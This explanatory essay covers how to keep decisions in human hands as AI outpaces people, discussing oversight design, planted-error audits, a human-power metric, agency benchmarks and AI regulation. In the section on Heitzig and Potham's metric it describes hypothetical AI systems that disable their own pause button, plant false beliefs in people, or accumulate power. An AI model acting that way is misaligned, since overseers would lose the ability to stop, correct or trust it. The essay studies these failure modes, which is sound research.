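In one clear case, people learned an idea from a machine and used it alone. Researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Its attacks showed that KataGo often misjudged a group of stones that formed a loop. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a top program in 2023 without a computer's help during play. But people can describe this trick in a sentence or two, which may not be true of most of what a Go program has learned.

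### Could people become more capable?

If people can learn only part of what AI discovers, they might try to raise human ability itself. Some ways of doing this could help much sooner than others.

Brain-computer interfaces turn signals from the brain into words or movements. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues reported that one had let a woman with paralysis communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. That restored part of an ability she had lost, but a faster connection might do much less for a healthy person. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimate that human thought and action run at only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in vastly more. If so, the main bottleneck is in the brain, and a faster connection wouldn't remove it.

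Parents using IVF could select embryos by their genes. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average, using the genetic scores of the time. More accurate scores would increase that gain, but the child would still need about twenty years to grow up and train. METR's time horizon for AI has recently doubled every four months. Even at a tenth of that pace, it would grow about fortyfold in eighteen years.

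Drugs work within an hour but seem to help little. Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017) gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo. Players on the drugs thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time, and a benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for those losses. Any gain was small compared with the gap of 600 or more rating points between the best human player and the best engines.

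AI tutoring is the quickest option, since millions of people already have a capable tutor on their phones, though the Turkish school experiment suggests that tutors have to make students do the thinking. Tutors could also teach AI's discoveries as they appear. But a tutor can't make a proof shorter than its ideas require, and if someone needs five years to learn a subject, AI may have advanced it further by then.

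None of these seems likely to let people keep up with AI at its current pace. They could still be worthwhile, because someone who understands a tenth of what an AI is doing can ask better questions than someone who understands none of it.

Implants also bring a new kind of dependence. More than 350 people received artificial retinas from Second Sight, which stopped supporting the devices after it ran into financial trouble. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that users whose devices failed could go blind again, with nobody to repair them. Losing part of one's ability to reason in this way could be worse, and a supplier that could switch off the implant or raise its price would have the sort of power over its customers that Pettit's rider has over the horse. If the implant worked by linking the brain to an AI, its owner would also be a poor check on that AI,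 for the same reason that his followers' agreement doesn't make Goldman's guru more credible. Education doesn't create this dependence, since people keep what they have learned if the tutoring company closes.

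## Which designs and rules keep decisions in human hands?

People who can't keep pace with AI can still choose how they use it. The usual proposal is to keep a "human in the loop", someone who must approve what the AI does. This isn't enough if that person approves whatever the AI recommends, as the loan officer does at the bank in the five-step argument.

### Could this person decide differently?

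A measure keeps a decision in human hands only if someone could realistically decide differently from the AI. That person needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad recommendation, enough time to look for one, the power to stop it, and an incentive to make the effort. All four are necessary. A credit risk expert with full veto power will still approve loans without checking them properly if she has 90 seconds for each, or if her bonus depends on how many she approves.

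Philosophers have a similar idea called meaningful human control, a phrase that comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what it requires. They note that someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but hardly in control. They set two necessary conditions for such control.

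The first is tracking, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and would behave differently if those were different. One image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly was only detecting snow in the background. Similarly, a lending model could do well by rejecting everyone from a poor district, but it would start making mistakes if a new factory opened there.

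The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Suppose the model's engineers know that it misjudges seasonal businesses but expect the bank to watch for this. The officer knows that she is responsible for the loans but thinks the model can handle any business. Nobody is in control, because no one person both understands the model's limits and knows they are responsible for the loans.

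A bank's board, rather than the loan officer, could control a model by setting its rules and testing the results, even if no one reviewed individual loans. Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a commander can deliberately use a weapon for an unlawful attack. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can follow someone's immediate wishes perfectly and still fail their longer-term ones. For example, an assistant might accept every meeting its user agrees to and leave no time for the book the user wanted to write.

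### Making people think before they agree

Mitchell and colleagues collect ways to design software so that people keep thinking. For example, the software can have users record their own view before they see the AI's, or let them choose when or whether to see the AI's answer. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of presenting AI advice. They asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with all three designs than when they immediately saw the advice and an explanation, but they still followed it often. Participants gave the worst ratings to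 the designs that helped them most. The designs also helped more for people who enjoy thinking hard, who presumably needed the help least.

Recording a view first can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with the help of an AI. When the radiologists had to give a provisional answer first, they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. That is useful if people are usually right when they disagree with the AI. The loan officer who could correct five of the model's errors but introduce fifteen would do better to pass her recorded view to someone else than to insist on it.

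An employer can impose these designs on its staff, but a company that sold a chatbot with a compulsory 30-second wait would probably lose customers to a competitor without one. Having the officer form a proper view of every application would also cost the bank nearly as much as having no AI. Once the model is far more accurate than the officer, the main reason to ask for her view is to keep her in practice.

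Planting errors is a cheaper way to check whether people are still reviewing recommendations carefully. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of guns and knives into X-rays of real luggage, so managers can see how many screeners catch. People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 30% of the targets when 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when half did. A bank that planted one faulty recommendation a week would make errors less rare and learn whether its officers were still reading the files. If an officer caught 40 of 50 in a year, her true detection rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%.

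Planted errors show whether an officer is paying attention, but they are a poor test of whether the officer knows enough to catch the model's mistakes, because a bank can only plant errors that somebody there knows how to make. As the gap widens, the planted errors may still be inconsistent payslips, while the model's real mistakes are ones that nobody at the bank would recognise. An officer could then catch every planted error and none of the real ones.

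Software can also give people fewer things to approve. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an AI agent should need approval only for actions that require human judgement, and should present related changes together instead of interrupting for each one. A computer can check the rest. This saves reviewers time and speeds up the work, so companies have good reason to adopt it. But it is difficult to decide in advance which actions require judgement, and it gets harder as agents take on work that their users don't understand.

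Most of these ideas come from research on older systems, and some are proposals by Mitchell and colleagues. It is unclear how well they would work together on AI agents.

### Keeping people able to take over

The best precedent for regular unaided practice is in aviation. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, because it worried that constant autopilot use was weakening their skills. In a study published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even if they seldom used those skills. The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. These results suggest that pilots need to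 practise such mental tasks more than they need to practise handling the aircraft.

A bank could have its officers assess a random 2% of applications without the model. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a year, and a full human review costs €400 instead of the usual €10. The 200 reviews would add €78,000 a year, or €7.80 per application. The model could still make the final decision on those loans, so the reviews wouldn't put applicants at a disadvantage. Officers might take the reviews less seriously if the model made the final decision, but the bank could reward them for predicting who repaid.

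A mortgage lender can afford that, but a company that makes thousands of tiny loans would find it harder to justify. Airlines are under less pressure to skip practice because regulators require training at all of them. A rule covering all banks could do the same for them.

Practice can keep people skilled enough to run a basic service without AI, even if the gap keeps growing. Their skills may still be far too low to check a much better AI. The bank's officers might never understand the model's best decisions, but they could keep lending, somewhat worse and much more slowly, if the bank had to turn the model off.

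Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating staff between work with and without AI, and assigning reviews to people who don't benefit from approval, so that a loan officer on commission, for example, doesn't check her own loans. These measures mainly address incentives, and neither depends on how alert the reviewer is. But rotation requires several people who can do the job, so a bank that has cut its last team to two people can't do much of it.

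People should also be given responsibility only for what they are actually able to control. This is one of the conditions for meaningful oversight in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop where researchers discussed this problem in schools. A teacher who must answer for 150 AI-marked essays but has only an hour to look at them is there mostly to take the blame. The researchers also warned that pressure to save money pushes schools towards full automation.

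Records of overrides can show whether these measures work. A falling override rate is ambiguous by itself, but if an officer is also catching far fewer planted errors and spending less time on complicated files, she has probably stopped reading the files. The bank can also check later whether her overrides were right, and it may find that they made the decisions worse. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use against the people it is supposed to help.

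### Can developers build AI that protects human agency?

Mitelut and colleagues wanted AI systems to treat human agency as a goal in its own right. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer a more detailed way to measure it. They define a person's power by how many different goals the person could reach, and how reliably. For each possible goal g, let V(g) be the chance that the person would reach it if they tried, given what they know, the mistakes they tend to make and how others behave. With Heitzig and Potham's preferred setting, their power W, in bits, is

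W = log₂ X, where X = V(g₁)² + V(g₂)² + … + V(gₙ)²

Squaring the chances makes reliable options count for more. Here is how it works for someone looking for a job:

| Her situation | X | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can have any one of eight jobs | 8 × 1² = 8 | 3 bits |
| She can have either of two jobs | 2 × 1² = 2 | 1 bit |
| She can choose between two employers, each of which picks one of two jobs for her by coin toss | 4 × 0.5² = 1 | 0 bits |
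| Someone else tosses a coin to give her one of two jobs | 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 | −1 bit |

The AI doesn't need to know which job she wants. This is an advantage over systems that try to learn people's wishes, because it gives the AI less reason to make those wishes simple.

To combine several people, the AI adds up 1/X for each of them and tries to keep the total low. If two people have two options each, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the AI left one person with a single option and gave the other a million, the total would be slightly more than 1, which is worse. Giving more options to someone who already has a choice can never make up for leaving another person without one.

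Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a tiny simulated grid world, where a locked door kept a person out of part of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way, without being told where the person wanted to go. The researchers also worked out that, in some simple situations, such an AI would offer people a manageable number of options and ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible.

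Other results are less reassuring. An AI that considered itself very useful to people might disable its own pause button, because pausing it would leave people with less power. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. It could also gain more power than it gave away, for example by making discoveries that only it could use.

The basic measure doesn't discourage dependence either, because help from the AI counts towards a person's power. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that it may fail. Suppose it can do everything for someone, who then has 16 options while it works and one if it breaks down. Or it can teach them, so that they have eight options either way. In a simplified version of the measure, the average of 1/X is 1/8 if it teaches them and

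(1 − p)/16 + p

if it doesn't, where p is the chance of a breakdown. Teaching is better when p is above 1/15, or about 7%. An AI that expected to be almost perfectly reliable would still make people dependent, so its developers might have to make it more pessimistic than the evidence warranted.

In principle, an objective like this could keep working as the gap widens, because people wouldn't have to check each decision. But they would have to trust the AI's estimate of what they could do. A grid with one door is also much simpler than an economy, and Heitzig and Potham themselves call for independent attempts to break the approach. An AI that taught its users and asked for confirmation would also be at a commercial disadvantage, because it would take longer than one that simply did the work.

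Researchers can already test whether AI models support people's agency. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with 500 simulated requests for each of six kinds of behaviour. Another AI model marked the answers.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helps with a choice based on the user's unusual values | 42.1% |
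| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life choice to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. More capable models were not reliably better. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored about 90% on social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Developers evidently knew how to produce this behaviour but stopped doing so, for reasons that are unclear.

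These models are old by late-2026 standards, and each test covered a single exchange, whereas people become dependent over months. The people who graded a sample of the answers also disagreed a good deal. Sturgeon and colleagues don't want developers to treat the scores as targets. Some users would reasonably prefer lower-scoring models, such as a busy programmer who wants an answer rather than a lesson.

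The test for important decisions will also become outdated. It assumes that people shouldn't rely on current chatbots for such choices, at least after one short exchange. If AI becomes much better at judging whether someone should leave a job, refusing to answer may only deprive users of good advice. The model could still give its advice with reasons and leave the choice to the user, but many users would follow the advice anyway.

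### Protecting human influence across a society

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for whole institutions, beginning with better statistics. Governments could measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how much popular culture humans still create. They could also measure how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. These figures would cost little to collect and may remain useful as the gap between humans and AI widens, but they only help if someone acts on them.

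Companies seem unlikely to volunteer the information. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies. Only four acknowledged loss of human agency as a risk of AI, and six overreliance or unsafe use. A company can manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish a statement and do nothing. But compulsory reporting can change behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that British listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they had to report them.

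A stronger measure is to reserve some decisions for people. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Agreement was fairly easy because launch decisions are extremely rare and neither country would gain commercially by automating them. Reserving every loan decision would cost far more. Governments could get more for their money by reserving choices about goals, such as how much risk banks should take to help first-time buyers. People could keep making such choices even as the intellectual gap widens, but only if they understood what the options would lead to. Even then, an AI that drew up the options could have much of the real authority.

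Governments could also limit how quickly organisations hand decisions over, so that people could take them back later. This wouldn't let people check a superior AI. In the earlier example, a country needed 400 loan officers and could triple their number every three years. To be able to return to 400 within three years, it would have to keep at least 134. No single bank would want to pay for them, and Athey and colleagues' model suggests that a firm's own reasons to protect human judgement disappear as AI improves. The government could pay with a tax on AI revenue, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest using to subsidise human work in important sectors.

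National rules that keep decisions in human hands are vulnerable to international competition. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if careful countries grow more slowly, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

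One of their more ambitious ideas is to give each person an AI representative that would argue for that person's interests and keep up with the AI systems on the other side. A resident with no time to read 200 planning applications a year could have a representative vote on all of them. Representatives would improve along with the rest of AI, so this measure suits a widening gap better than most other measures do. Competition would probably encourage their use too, because people with a good representative would get better deals.

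The representatives' accuracy would matter less than whether their mistakes favored the same side. Suppose 55% of a town's residents support a new tram line and 45% oppose it. If the representatives get one vote in ten wrong at random, 54% of the votes still support the tram. But if they wrongly oppose it on behalf of one supporter in ten and never make the opposite mistake, support falls to 49.5% and the tram loses, even though they make only about half as many mistakes.

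A town could look for such a bias by asking a random sample of residents how they would have voted. But residents would have to know enough to answer, and after ten years of leaving planning to an AI, many might just ask the AI how to answer. Residents would also need to be able to dismiss a representative and choose one from a company with no stake in trams.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so it would apply to the mortgages in the five-step argument. Providers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice problems and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's decisions, and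 stop it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems. The duties start in August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mostly provided more time.

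In a later article, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (2026), Mills cites a European Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. For a bank with 10,000 applications a year, that is at most about €4 per application in the first year, far less than the €400 for a full human review. Compliance is affordable partly because the Act doesn't require such reviews.

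Article 14 gives the officer power and some of the knowledge she needs, but does much less about her time and incentives. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general do little to address whether people can realistically do what the rules require at each decision. A bank might satisfy much of the article by giving the officer training, a clear screen and a stop button, but then allow her only two minutes per file. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't make her immune to it.

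In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for officials to justify faulty or controversial systems by pointing to the human who is supposedly in charge. That person can also take the blame when something goes wrong.

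Green would make a public agency show that an algorithm is appropriate for the job and that there is good evidence for the proposed kind of human oversight. The public would review the agency's case before it could use the system. The agency could gather some of this evidence by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If trained reviewers caught only 20% of them, the agency could hardly claim that human review made the system safe. This approach should remain useful for longer than a general duty to oversee, because it forces people to confront the point at which oversight stops working. It also costs more, and an agency that had already dismissed its experts would have trouble refusing the system.

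An international rule could reduce competitive pressure. On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for an international "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The day before, the leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute had written to him that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems, as Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

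The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims for the compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Britain hopes to agree the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027, and the institute is due to publish proposed standards for discussion.

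The first aim is more demanding than Article 14's stop button, since it requires people to be able to tell when to press it. But there is no agreed text yet, and no evidence that governments would enforce one against their own companies. The aims also mostly concern developers and dangerous systems. A bank that gradually let an aligned model make all its loan decisions might break none of them, as long as someone could still tell when the model was going wrong. That would depend on things the announcement doesn't cover, such as how many loan officers the country had kept and how often they practised.
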